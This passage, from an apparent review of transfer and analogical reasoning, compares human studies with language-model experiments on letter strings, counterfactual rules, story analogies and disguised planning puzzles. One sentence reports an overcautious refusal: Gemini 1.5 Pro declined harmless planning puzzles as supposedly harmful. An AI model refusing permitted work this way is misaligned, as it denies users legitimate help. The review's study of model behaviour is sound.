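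Barnett and Ceci considered it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer. *Multi-Dimensional Assessment for AI Cognition (MAAC)* (2026), which proposes a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses their taxonomy to grade transfer tests and faces the same problem. One of its proposed measures is how steeply performance falls as transfer distance grows. If a test changes the topic and the question format and also removes the source from the context, testers cannot tell from the size of the fall which change caused it. They need to change one dimension at a time, or test enough combinations of changes to estimate each effect separately.

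### Detterman's objection and tests that include learning

The psychologist Douglas Detterman argued in the opening chapter of *Transfer on Trial* (1993) that most studies had failed to find transfer, and that the rest had found it only by very generous criteria. He said that in some of these, the experimenter had prompted people to use the earlier material, and in others the new task was so similar to the old one that success was trivial.

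The complaint about prompting applies to students who solved the radiation problem after a hint, but much less to those who solved it unprompted a week after intensive training. Researchers have no agreed line between trivial transfer and ordinary learning. Pan and Rickard excluded studies that changed only the time or place because they considered those changes too minor.

In *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, Schwartz, Bransford and Sears (2005) replied that Detterman's definition of transfer, the degree to which people repeat a behaviour in a new situation, was too narrow. By that standard, adults who compare prices in a shop without using the methods they learned at school show no transfer, even if school helped them to invent a better method. Schwartz and colleagues cite a comparison of Brazilian bookmakers who all used similar procedures for routine bets. Those with more schooling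 were better at finding methods for unfamiliar bets. This evidence is correlational, and people who stay in school longer may differ in other ways.

Their larger objection was to the form of the usual test, which they call sequestered problem solving. People work alone, with no new information and no chance to try an idea and revise it. Bransford and Schwartz had proposed in 1999 that researchers should also measure preparation for future learning, or how well earlier experience prepares someone to learn something new. For example, when people switch from one word processor to another, old habits often get in the way at first and the benefit of experience appears only after some practice, so a test with a single attempt would record only the harm.

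In one demonstration, the researcher Kay Burgess asked ten- and eleven-year-olds and college students to write a plan for increasing the number of bald eagles in their state. Both groups' plans were unworkable. Burgess then asked what they would like to know to improve them. The children asked about isolated facts, such as what eagles eat, while the college students asked which ecosystems support eagles and what had caused the decline. In a later version with school principals, almost all the plans failed again, but the principals distrusted their first ideas and began to search for information online.

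This shows that a failed solution can hide useful knowledge, but it is weak evidence about what produced that knowledge, because college students are older than schoolchildren and differ from them in many ways besides education. The demonstration also did not test whether better questions led to better learning, although they should.

The double-transfer design addresses both problems. Experimenters randomly assign students to one of two ways of studying a topic and later give everyone a test with a difficult target problem. For half the students in each group, the test also contains a learning resource, such as a worked example of a related problem. These students have to transfer twice, first by using their earlier learning to understand the resource and then by applying what they learned from it to the target.

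Suppose that 30 per cent of each group solve the target without the resource, and that 60 per cent of group A and 35 per cent of group B solve it with the resource. A conventional test, which omits the resource, would show no difference between the two ways of studying. In the double-transfer test, the resource raises group A's success rate by 30 percentage points and group B's by 5, so group A's way of studying prepared students better by 25 points.

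Researchers could run the same design on two copies of a language model fine-tuned on different material. A closed-book test would be the sequestered test, and a worked example in the prompt could be the resource. The example must not contain the answer to the target, because the model could copy it.

### What cognitive training teaches about controls

Thorndike and Woodworth attributed the change between their two measurements to the training, provided nothing else had affected the tests. Later research on cognitive training shows how hard that condition is to meet. In these studies, people practise demanding tasks for days or weeks. The tasks often tax working memory, the ability to hold and use information despite distractions. Researchers then test whether the practice has improved a broader ability, such as fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

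People who take a reasoning test twice often do better the second time, so researchers need an untrained group for comparison. A passive control group takes both tests and does nothing in between. Comparing the trained group with this one accounts for practice on the test, but not for the extra effort trained people may make because they have spent weeks in a programme and expect to improve. An active control group does something equally demanding that should not affect the ability being tested.

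Suppose a trained group gains 6 points on a reasoning test: 2 from having taken the test before, 3 from expectation and effort, and 1 from the training itself. A passive control group gains 2 points, so the training appears to add 4. An active control group gains 5, because it also benefits from expectation and effort, so the comparison gives the correct answer of 1. This works only if the control activity creates the same expectations as the training and does not itself improve reasoning. If it does improve reasoning, the comparison will underestimate the effect of training.

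Foster, Harrison and colleagues (2017) used a carefully chosen active control in *Do the Effects of Working Memory Training Depend on Baseline Ability Level?* Their 116 participants each completed 20 training sessions. Two groups practised memory tasks, such as remembering letters while solving simple sums. The third searched grids of Es and Ts for a single F and reported which way it faced, because earlier research had found that the speed of such searches is unrelated to working memory. In every group, the task became harder as people improved, and they earned bonuses for progress. The memory training did not transfer to different abilities. The control was imperfect because the search sessions were shorter than the memory sessions at the harder levels.

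Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, reviewed the wider evidence, which also covers video games, music, chess and games that involve physical exercise. Their analysis of near and far transfer pooled 14 meta-analyses with 21,968 participants. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12 standard deviations, equivalent to about 2 points on an IQ scale, when they included every type of control group and did not correct for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. When they corrected for this bias and kept only studies with active controls, the average was 0.00, and none of the ten estimates for particular kinds of training and participants was above 0.02. Near transfer remained after they controlled for placebo effects.

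Gobet and Sala changed two things at once, so the drop from 0.12 to zero does not show how much the type of control matters. They do report, however, that after adjusting for baseline differences, the type of control group was the only appreciable source of real variation between studies. Foster and colleagues describe the same pattern in a meta-analysis of memory training, where studies found far transfer with passive controls but not with active ones.

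Au and colleagues, who had earlier reported gains in fluid intelligence from memory training, dispute this explanation. They compared control groups directly and found that passive and active groups improved by about the same amount. If expectation produced the apparent benefits of training, active groups should have improved more. But many active controls may be too dull to create the expectations that the real training does, or studies with passive controls may differ in other ways, such as their size or participants. Comparing studies cannot settle this, so researchers would need to randomly assign people within one study to training, an active control or a passive control, and measure what each group expected.

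Whoever is right about expectations, these findings are weak evidence about whether people can apply a particular method to a new problem. Foster and colleagues define far transfer as improvement on a task with no structural similarity to the training. The fortress and tumour problems have almost the same structure, so transfer between them would not count as far transfer. Likewise, a language model could apply the pairing trick to a new counting problem without having become better at reasoning in general.

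The lesson about controls does carry over. A gain on the target task is evidence for a particular cause only when researchers compare it with a task or condition that shares everything except that cause. For example, to test whether practice tests produce learning that transfers, Pan and Rickard compared people who had taken practice tests with people who had studied the same material again. If they had used people who had done nothing as the control, they would have credited the tests with the benefit of seeing the material twice. The tests had an advantage of 0.40 standard deviations, but after correction for publication bias there was often no transfer left under unfavourable conditions.

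The right comparison depends on which cause a study is testing. In Gick and Holyoak's second experiment, the fortress group's lead of 68 percentage points over the group with no story measures the full effect of the fortress story. Its lead of 27 points over the parade group, whose story had the same solution, measures roughly how much the match between the fortress problem and the target problem added.

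The same choice arises when a researcher gives a language model a worked example of the pairing trick and then asks it to count the entries in all subsets of ten objects. Suppose the model succeeds 75 per cent of the time with the example and 40 per cent without it. The example may have taught the method, but it also lengthened the prompt and showed how to lay out an answer. A better control is an example that adds the numbers one by one, with the same length, topic and format. If the model succeeds 55 per cent of the time with that example, the pairing method accounts for 20 of the 35 points. Testing each example on a problem where pairing is useless would be a further check, because any advantage for the pairing example there could not come from the method.

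## Analogy experiments that give language models the source

The simplest way to run the human experiments on a language model is to put the source in the prompt. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) did this with the fortress story and the radiation problem. When the prompt contained only the problem, GPT-3's answer was to inject a source of radiation into the tumour. When the fortress story came first, its answer was to use weak rays from several directions, and its output correctly matched the general to the doctor and the army to the rays. When the prompt also included two irrelevant stories, the answer was again the injection. Adding a hint to consider the earlier stories restored the weak-ray solution.

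Gick and Holyoak's students had shown the same pattern, but Webb and colleagues reported only example responses for GPT-3, not success rates. The story may also have prompted GPT-3 to recall the answer rather than draw an analogy. Psychologists have written about the radiation problem for decades, often alongside the fortress story and the solution, so GPT-3's training data almost certainly included all three. The model's failure on the problem alone doesn't rule out recall, because a model can store an answer that it produces only for some prompts.

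### Adapting the human design

To rule out recall, an experimenter has to write both a new source and a new target. Using invented names is not enough, because the underlying problem may still be familiar. Invented words can also make the task harder for unrelated reasons. Lampinen and colleagues saw signs of this when they replaced the names of their fictional celebrities with nonsense words.

With a new pair, four kinds of prompt cover most of the human design.

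| Condition | Contents of the prompt | What success reflects |
|---|---|---|
| No source | The target | Prior ability, including any recall |
| Irrelevant source | A story of similar length with a different structure, then the target | Prior ability plus any effect of a longer prompt |
| Source without a hint | The source among several distractor stories, then the target | Picking out the source and applying it |
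| Source with a hint | The same stories and target, with a note that one story may help | Mostly applying the source |

Each run needs a fresh context, since an earlier answer left in the conversation would act as another source. The experimenter also needs many pairs, because a hundred runs on one pair measure how much the model's output varies but don't show whether the result holds for other problems. To keep wording from affecting the scores, the experimenter should list in advance the relations a correct solution must contain. Scorers who don't know which condition an answer came from can then check for those relations.

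Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz (2025) came close to this design in *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* They gave 199 business students and 60 fresh runs of GPT-4 two source stories and then one of two new target problems. One story was the radiation problem with its solution. It matches a problem about a factory whose supplies exceed what either the roads or the railway can carry, where the solution is to split them between routes. In the other story, shipwrecked sailors praise dolphins for pushing them to shore, but the sailors pushed out to sea never came back to tell their side. This matches a problem about a voluntary training course that looked successful because the company had heard only from people who finished it.

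The researchers scored the answers against diagrams of the causal relations, which they had drawn up beforehand.

| Target | Hint | People who solved it | GPT-4 runs that solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | No | 6% | 1 of 15 |
| Factory | Yes | 9% | 15 of 15 |
| Training course | No | 20% | 14 of 15 |
| Training course | Yes | 37% | 15 of 15 |

Puranam and colleagues describe no condition without the stories, so the earlier formula for source access can give only a range for each problem. For the factory problem, GPT-4's rate was 7 per cent without a hint and 100 per cent with one, so the estimated probability of access is at most 7 per cent, assuming the stories did no harm. For the training problem, the estimate could be anywhere from zero to 93 per cent. GPT-4 may not have needed a story there, since survivorship bias, the tendency to overlook failures, is a common topic in its training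 data.

The researchers also recorded which story each answer credited. Without a hint, GPT-4's answers never credited either one. With a hint, they credited the relevant story in all 30 runs and the irrelevant one in 29. One answer to the factory problem cited the dolphins as inspiration for underwater delivery drones. Among the 92 people who received a hint, 30 credited the relevant story and 12 the irrelevant one. Puranam and colleagues concluded that people were better at judging which analogies fit. That may be so, but the irrelevant story evidently did not stop GPT-4 from solving every problem in the hint condition. Crediting a story is weak evidence that it produced the solution. A stronger test would keep the hint and replace the relevant story with an irrelevant one. If GPT-4 still solved the factory problem every time, the relevant story could not have been the cause.

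### The letter-string dispute

Much of the debate about analogy in language models concerns smaller problems that use strings of letters. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m because they see the change as replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. These problems present the source with the target, so they test mapping and application but not source access.

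Webb and colleagues generated a large set of such problems with six kinds of change, including extending a sequence, removing a repeated letter and sorting. In harder versions, the target differed from the source in up to three further ways, such as having doubled letters or running backwards. GPT-3 did better overall than 57 undergraduates, mainly on the problems without these further differences. It also beat the average student on new matrix puzzles made of digits. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve analogy problems without training on them.

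The ordinary alphabet, however, appears throughout a model's training data. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tested GPT-3 with a shuffled alphabet and with larger steps between letters. Its accuracy was low on four of the six kinds of problem, while people still did well.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) varied the alphabet more systematically. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the letters with a list of symbols, and included the new alphabet in each prompt. As a comprehension check, they asked the models which letter came just after or before a given one. The table shows accuracy on the simplest analogies, averaged over all the alphabets, and on the checks that involved moved letters.

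| Solver | Analogies | Next letter | Previous letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-3 | 49% | 82% | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 95% | 75% |
| GPT-4 | 45% | 100% | 97% |

People's accuracy stayed roughly level across the alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell, most with symbols. If anything, the averages overstate the models' accuracy relative to people's, because symbol problems made up 14 per cent of the human answers but only 2 per cent of the models'. The human advantage shrank on harder problems. With three further differences between source and target, people solved 26 per cent and GPT-4 solved 20 per cent.

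Given the comprehension checks, GPT-4's failures are hard to blame on a misunderstanding of the new alphabet, but that explanation is more plausible for GPT-3. Even a simple problem requires at least two look-ups, one to recognise the change and one to apply it. If each has an independent 82 per cent chance of success, both succeed only 67 per cent of the time.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the models had failed at counting, not at analogy. They argued that a solver must convert each letter into its position in the list to use a shuffled alphabet, and that language models were known to count badly. They therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, and it used code to look up the positions of letters without being told to. It solved 70 of 120 problems, which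 was not significantly different from how people did, while GPT-4 without code did significantly worse than people.

Hodel and West's problems had appeared online before this GPT-4 version's training cutoff, so Webb and colleagues checked for contamination. With code, GPT-4 did about as well on a new shuffled alphabet as on the published problems. Without code, an older version whose training data ended before the problems appeared did about as badly as the newer one. Both results are evidence that GPT-4 wasn't recalling the published answers.

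The comparison between GPT-4 with and without code is flawed because the version without code was prompted to give only the answer, while the version with code could write out its reasoning at length. Some of the gain may have come from the written reasoning rather than from better counting. A fair control would allow the same written reasoning but no code.

The errors offer some support for the counting explanation. GPT-4 failed 9 of 10 problems in which a sequence had to continue with a step of two letters, and in those 9 it had not used code to measure the step. But it also failed all 20 problems that required repairing one wrong letter in a sequence, and 16 of those answers fitted another valid rule. Letter strings often allow more than one rule. For example, a change that sorts five letters can also be seen as swapping the second and fourth. If a less popular rule counts as an error,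 the score measures agreement with human preferences as well as the ability to draw an analogy.

Lewis and Mitchell rejected the claim that the problems require counting. A solver only needs to find the next letter, without working out that it is the twenty-fifth. Counting also doesn't easily explain GPT-4's failure on their matrix puzzles. When they moved the empty cell from the bottom right corner to a random position, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81 to 48 per cent, while people's rose from 72 to 77 per cent. GPT-4 had correctly located the empty cell in all nine comprehension checks. When the last cell is empty, the answer continues the text, which is what models are trained to do in pretraining. When the empty cell is elsewhere, the model must also use what comes after it. Replacing the digits with symbols barely changed GPT-4's accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols are not always an obstacle.

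Neither side's results suggest that the models had stored answers to these particular strings, which the researchers had generated in large numbers. The models more likely reused the familiar order of the ordinary alphabet and had trouble substituting another. On the earlier scale of reuse, this is closer to filling a known template with new values than to applying a method that works for any ordered list.

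### Near and far transfer in children, adults and models

Adults may cope so well with strange alphabets because they have had years of practice with puzzles. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, therefore compared 62 adults and four models with 42 children aged seven to nine. Everyone attempted five short letter-string problems in the Latin alphabet, then matching problems in the Greek alphabet and finally in a list of keyboard symbols. The researchers treated the Greek problems as near transfer and the symbol problems as far transfer. Each model completed about as many sets of problems as there were adults.

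| Solver | Latin | Greek (near) | Symbols (far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o scores nearly as well as adults and much better than children on Latin letters. With symbols, the children score 19 percentage points higher than GPT-4o, although their accuracy hardly changes. From the Latin-letter results alone, one would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4o would handle a new alphabet better than the children.

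Stevenson and colleagues also tested whether the models could find letters one or two places before or after a given one. Llama had trouble doing this with a list of symbols, so weak look-up skills may explain much of its drop. Claude did about equally well on this check in all three alphabets, even though its accuracy on the analogies fell from 68 to 46 per cent. Its difficulty seems to have been combining the look-ups with the rest of the problem. In a separate test of single rules, all four models could repeat letters in any alphabet, which doesn't require knowing their order. They had more trouble moving backwards or two places forwards in the symbol list.

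The models had the advantage of a worked example, which the people did not get, and of seeing their earlier answers in the conversation. Their main disadvantage was the ten-token limit on each answer, which left no room for written reasoning. The alphabets came in a fixed order, so people had practice before they reached the symbols, which may have hidden a small drop in their performance. "Far" is also a strong word for a test that changes only the alphabet, keeps the same rules and leaves the source in view.

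All these models date from 2022 to 2024, and Lewis and Mitchell excluded models trained to reason at length. Researchers have been slow to replace these results. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) still used the letter-string scores of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to compare machine and human analogy. Those scores come from models that answered immediately, without written reasoning, and are a poor guide to what current models can do.

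### Recognising an analogous story

Stories can test richer relations. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus wrote 18 sets, each with a source story and two possible matches. The matches share characters and have similar events, but only one has the same causal structure as the source. In one set, a teacher sets fire to the principal's office after the principal refuses the staff a pay rise. In the true match, a sailor blows up the captain's cabin after the captain refuses the crew a holiday, while in the false match the explosion comes before the refusal.

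Lewis and Mitchell found that GPT-4 was right on all 18 sets when the true match came first, but on 13 when it came second. People scored 78 per cent in either order. Rewriting the true match so that its sentences no longer resembled those of the source lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 86 to 72 per cent and people's from 78 to 70 per cent. With only 18 sets, the difference between those two drops could easily be due to chance.

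In *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models*, Inani, Kabra and colleagues (2025) ran each set 100 times on four models, listing the true match first in half the runs. GPT-4o chose correctly 82 per cent of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 85 per cent, the same as people in an earlier experiment. Their smaller versions scored 70 and 65 per cent. When the researchers asked each model to write hints for itself before choosing, all four improved, and the two larger models scored higher than people, at 89 and 92 per cent.

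Unlike the hints in human experiments, these contain no outside information about which story is relevant. In Inani and colleagues' example, the hint is that revenge is the motive in the true match and that the events of the false one seem out of order, which is almost enough to identify the true match. The improvement is better understood as a benefit of reasoning before answering.

A much simpler method was right 78 per cent of the time on the 18 sets. Inani and colleagues used BERT, an older language model, to turn each story into a list of numbers, then picked the candidate whose numbers were closer to the source's, without mapping one story onto another. This may have worked because, as Lewis and Mitchell had noticed, the true matches often followed the source sentence by sentence. A model that scores 82 per cent on these stories could therefore owe most of its success to similar wording.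 The stories have also been in print since 1993, so they may have been in the model's training data.

Inani and colleagues then tested whether the same sets were difficult for both models and people. Only one of the eight combinations of model and prompt, using the smaller GPT-4o model, showed a significant correlation with human accuracy. Eight independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce at least one such result by chance about a third of the time. So similar overall scores are little evidence that models and people solve the problems in the same way.

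The result is clearer when the false matches look more like the source than the true match does. Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-Derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*, summarised earlier studies in which models did as well as people on near analogies but often scored below chance on far ones. Because guessing would produce scores around chance, the lower scores suggest that surface similarity drew the models towards the wrong story.

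### A source in the weights

In all these experiments, the source was in the prompt. A test of source access requires the source to be in the model's weights. Researchers can fine-tune a model on a new source to put it there and still know exactly what the model learned.

Lampinen and colleagues' controlled comparison, described earlier using its fictional celebrities, included several other datasets. One consisted of arguments about invented things, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", from which it follows that all troff are yomp. Without the dataset (a no-source condition), the model scored at chance. Fine-tuning on the dataset raised its accuracy somewhat above chance, while putting the dataset in the prompt raised it much more. The prompt also had an advantage over fine-tuning, though a smaller one, in a larger network of facts about 110 invented categories. However,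 the prompt barely helped when the dataset contained only one fact about a category and the model had to infer the rest from it.

These tests mostly involve drawing conclusions from facts, but a preliminary experiment came closer to testing whether a method transfers. Lampinen and colleagues invented a procedure that transforms expressions much as differentiation does, and tested the model on combinations of the procedure's rules that the examples had not covered. Again, the model did better with the examples in the prompt, especially when there were few of them.

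The researchers narrowed the gap by having a model write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences of the dataset, which they added to the fine-tuning data. On many tests, the fine-tuned model then did better than the model with the original data in its prompt. This is useful in practice, but it changes what the test measures. Once "glon are less dangerous than femp" is in the training data, a correct answer to the reversed question may be recall of an inference made earlier, when a model wrote the extra data.

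In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) connected these failures to a classic finding about animals. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When they were later hungry or thirsty, they went straight to the right places, so they had learned the locations before they had any use for them. The researchers argue that language models mostly lack this ability, and give as one example the failure to reverse facts learned in fine-tuning. However, some earlier studies found that models could combine facts from separate training documents, though usually with low accuracy.

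Language models' difficulty with reversed questions about celebrities is more like the trouble with rearranged cues and answers that Pan and Rickard found in people than like people's failure to use a fortress story they remember. The model and the people who fail to use the story have both stored something useful and can reproduce it in its original form, but don't apply it to a new task. However, the human failures arise mainly when the source and target look different, as fortresses and tumours do. A reversed question repeats the description from the model's training data, so it already contains a strong cue.

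Nearly all the students who had memorised the fortress story could use it after a hint, without seeing the text again. A model with the source in its prompt gets far more help than a hint, because it has the entire text. The equivalent test would be to fine-tune a model on a new source and then mention in the prompt that the source is relevant, without repeating its text.

Suppose a model solves 10 per cent of target problems before fine-tuning, 15 per cent after it, 40 per cent with such a hint, and 80 per cent with the full source in the prompt. The access formula gives 5/30, or 17 per cent, so the model would rarely find the source without a hint, much like the students. The further rise from 40 to 80 per cent would suggest that the model also uses the source less well from memory than from the prompt. Fine-tuning a second copy of the model on an irrelevant method would show how much of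 each gain came from the source itself.

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues propose giving models something like human episodic memory, which stores particular experiences and can recall them in full. In their experiments, a system that returned relevant training examples to the context did better on many of the tests where ordinary training had failed. The system also needed training examples in which earlier information helped with a later part of the same example, apparently because these taught the model to use what the memory returned. However, the researchers used what they call an oracle to select the relevant examples for the model. Most of Gick and Holyoak's students failed to find the relevant source without a hint, and here the oracle did that step. The result therefore shows that finding the right source helps, but not that a model can find it unaided.

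## Counterfactual tasks that keep the skill and change the rules

The experiments with invented alphabets tested whether models could apply a simple rule after the order of the letters had changed. Other researchers have made similar changes to tasks in arithmetic, programming, chess and more. In these counterfactual tasks the prompt states the changed rule, so the model doesn't have to find a source in its weights, but it must avoid the answer that would be right under the usual rule.

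Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 such tasks. They expected a model with a general procedure to do about equally well under the usual and the changed rules, and a model whose procedure was tied to the usual rules to do worse under the changed ones. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy, averaged where a row covers several changed versions. The prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning in every task except writing programs.

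| Task | What changed | Usual rules | Changed rules | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Writing programs | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 83% | 41% | 78% |
| Finding a sentence's subject and verb | Word order | 76% | 69% | 97% |
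| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 99% | 83% | 97% |
| Locating objects in a room | Compass directions rotated | 98% | 15% | 100% |
| Drawing objects with code | Objects upside down or rotated | 86% | 50% | 91% |
| Fingering guitar chords | Strings tuned differently | 43% | 17% | 100% |
| Naming a note in a melody | Key | 64% | 45% | 94% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 88% | 54% | 100% |
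| Completing a trio in the card game SET | One matching rule inverted | 100% | 61% | 96% |

For the comprehension check in chess, the model had to give the new starting squares of the knights and bishops. In base 9, it had to give the next number, such as 30 after 28. GPT-4 passed 90 per cent of the base-9 checks, so a misunderstood instruction can't explain most of its failures on the sums. An early Claude model passed only 48 per cent, so its accuracy of about 1 per cent on the sums is much harder to interpret.

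A model that passes a comprehension check can still lapse halfway through a longer problem. It can correctly answer that 30 follows 28 in base 9, then slip back into base 10 in the second column of a sum. Examining the wrong answers can reveal this.

### Why 89 differs from other wrong answers

The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9. In base 10, the units add up to 9 and the tens to 8. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, and "10" stands for nine, so when the units add up to nine, the solver writes 0 and carries 1. The next column is 2 + 6 + 1, which is also nine, so the solver again writes 0 and carries 1, giving 100. Converting to base 10 confirms this, since 27 becomes 25, 62 becomes 56, and their sum is 81, or nine times nine.

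Suppose a model outputs 89. This is the base-10 answer, and it contains a digit that doesn't exist in base 9. A failed attempt at base-9 addition would rarely produce this number. A solver that forgot the first carry, for example, would output 80, which is also wrong but suggests that the solver applied the new rule to the units. An answer such as 63 fits neither a base-10 habit nor an obvious slip in base 9, so it is little evidence for either. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore fail for different reasons, so a combined test should count habitual errors separately.

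The answer 89 is evidence of habit, but the model didn't necessarily recall the answer. It may have memorized "27 + 62 = 89", or it may have added the columns correctly in the wrong base.

The test also needs problems on which adding in base 10 gives the wrong answer. The sum 21 + 34 is 55 in both base 9 and base 10, so a model that ignored the instruction would still get it right. Wu and colleagues excluded such sums from the changed bases, so every base-9 sum involved a carry, while about a quarter of random two-digit sums in base 10 do not. This difference is too small to explain the gap in accuracy. Even if all of GPT-4's base-10 errors fell on sums with a carry, its accuracy on those sums would still be about 98 per cent.

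### Changed arithmetic in later models

The results from 2023 are now mainly of historical interest. Later reasoning models, trained to reason at length before they answer, do better on some changed tasks. The published tests of arithmetic in unusual number bases mostly cover small or open models, so they don't show what the strongest current systems can do.

In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight reasoning models many sums and products in bases 7 and 10, with numbers of up to ten digits, and 32 attempts at each. Every model solved every base-10 sum at least once. On average, 40 per cent of the base-7 multiplication problems remained unsolved after all 32 attempts, the highest share for any combination of base and operation.

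The smallest model solved only 4 of 50 three-digit sums in base 7 on its first attempt, but it solved 49 of them at least once in 32 attempts. Blind guessing would rarely achieve that, because there are hundreds of possible answers. The model could evidently add in base 7, but unreliably. In contrast, it never correctly multiplied numbers with seven or more digits in base 7.

A model may also have a skill that it doesn't use by default. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, asked small reasoning models questions such as "What is 6 + 3 in base-7?" (the answer is 12). By default, the models mostly reasoned straight through without checking their work. When they forced the reasoning to begin with a word such as "Okay", which tended to make it longer and include more checks, accuracy rose by up to 60 per cent. Failure under the default prompt is therefore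 weak evidence that a model can't follow the changed rule.

Some models trained for reasoning still do worse when the rules change. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that the score of a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning fell from 75 to 41 per cent when the rules contradicted familiar facts, and that of a 3-billion-parameter version fell from 64 to 36 per cent. Long reasoning can also hurt when a model has to work out the changed rule for itself. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025), ordinary models identified one unusual chess rule 55 to 65 per cent of the time, while their reasoning counterparts stayed below 25 per cent. However, that task tests how well a model infers a rule, not how well it applies one it has been given.

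### Probable tasks and probable answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) proposed a more general explanation for such gaps. Because pretraining rewards a model for predicting likely text, they expected accuracy to depend on how common the task is and how probable the correct answer is as text, even when a fixed rule determines the answer. They expected the probability of the input to matter too, but less.

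One task in "Embers of Autoregression" was to decode a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence saying that something was not planned from the beginning when the shift was 13. When the shift was 12, it output "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." In another example, it correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31. The rare version of each task takes about as many steps as the common one, so a longer computation is not a good explanation for these failures.

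GPT-4's accuracy depended on how probable the correct answer was, even when the rule stayed the same. It decoded 51 per cent of ciphers correctly when the hidden message was a likely sentence, but only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely string of words. Its accuracy at reversing a list of words fell from 97 per cent when the answer was likely to 53 per cent when it was unlikely.

The model's sentence about the apocalypse was a fluent replacement for the cipher's solution, not a recalled answer. A person decoding a smudged message also fills gaps with likely words, which helps if the message is ordinary but causes errors if it is strange. The results show that expectations about text influence the model's answers, but not that the model has seen those answers before.

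A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks had nearly disappeared. The model formed acronyms correctly 100 per cent of the time from the first letters of words and 99.9 per cent of the time from the second letters.

Differences were hard to detect with scores this high, so the researchers made some tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1-preview sorted the list into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse order. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely messages to 92 per cent for the most likely.

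The model also wrote much longer working for the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks, though its accuracy was nearly the same. As with the marching-band problem, accuracy alone would not have shown the difference.

### Planning puzzles in disguise

Another way to remove familiar cues is to keep every rule and change all the names. In Blocksworld, a standard puzzle in planning research, the solver must rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern. *PlanBench* (2022) includes disguised versions that replace the names of the actions, objects and relations with misleading words or random strings. A conventional planning program treats the ordinary and disguised versions as identical. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-3 and similar models produced fewer successful plans in early tests when the names were disguised. When asked for the shortest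 plan, no model solved more than 8 of 600 disguised problems.

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) repeated the test with newer models. Llama 3.1 405B solved 63 per cent of the ordinary problems but only 1 per cent of those with misleading names. The figures for o1-preview were 98 and 53 per cent. It solved 37 per cent of problems with random names, although a change in the prompt's format may have caused part of that further drop.

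Misleading names can cause failures unrelated to planning, a problem that random strings avoid. Valmeekam and colleagues got no results from Gemini 1.5 Pro on the disguised problems because it refused to answer, on the grounds that doing so would be harmful.

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new problems from eight kinds of planning task and checked every plan with a program. Some of the problems were far larger than the earlier puzzles.

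| Model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

The best conventional planner solved 234 problems with either set of names. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nearly as many of the disguised problems, which is strong evidence against the earlier view that language models can plan only with the help of familiar words.

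Disguised names don't always hide where a puzzle came from. In its written working, Gemini often identified four of the eight kinds of task from their structure alone, but it never identified the other four. Disguise lowered its score by 7 problems in each half, from 104 to 97 on the tasks it recognised and from 141 to 134 on the others. If it had depended on recognising the task, the drop should have been larger where recognition failed. Its working became much longer with the disguised names, so the original names had still reduced how much it needed to write.

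### The same structure with a different story

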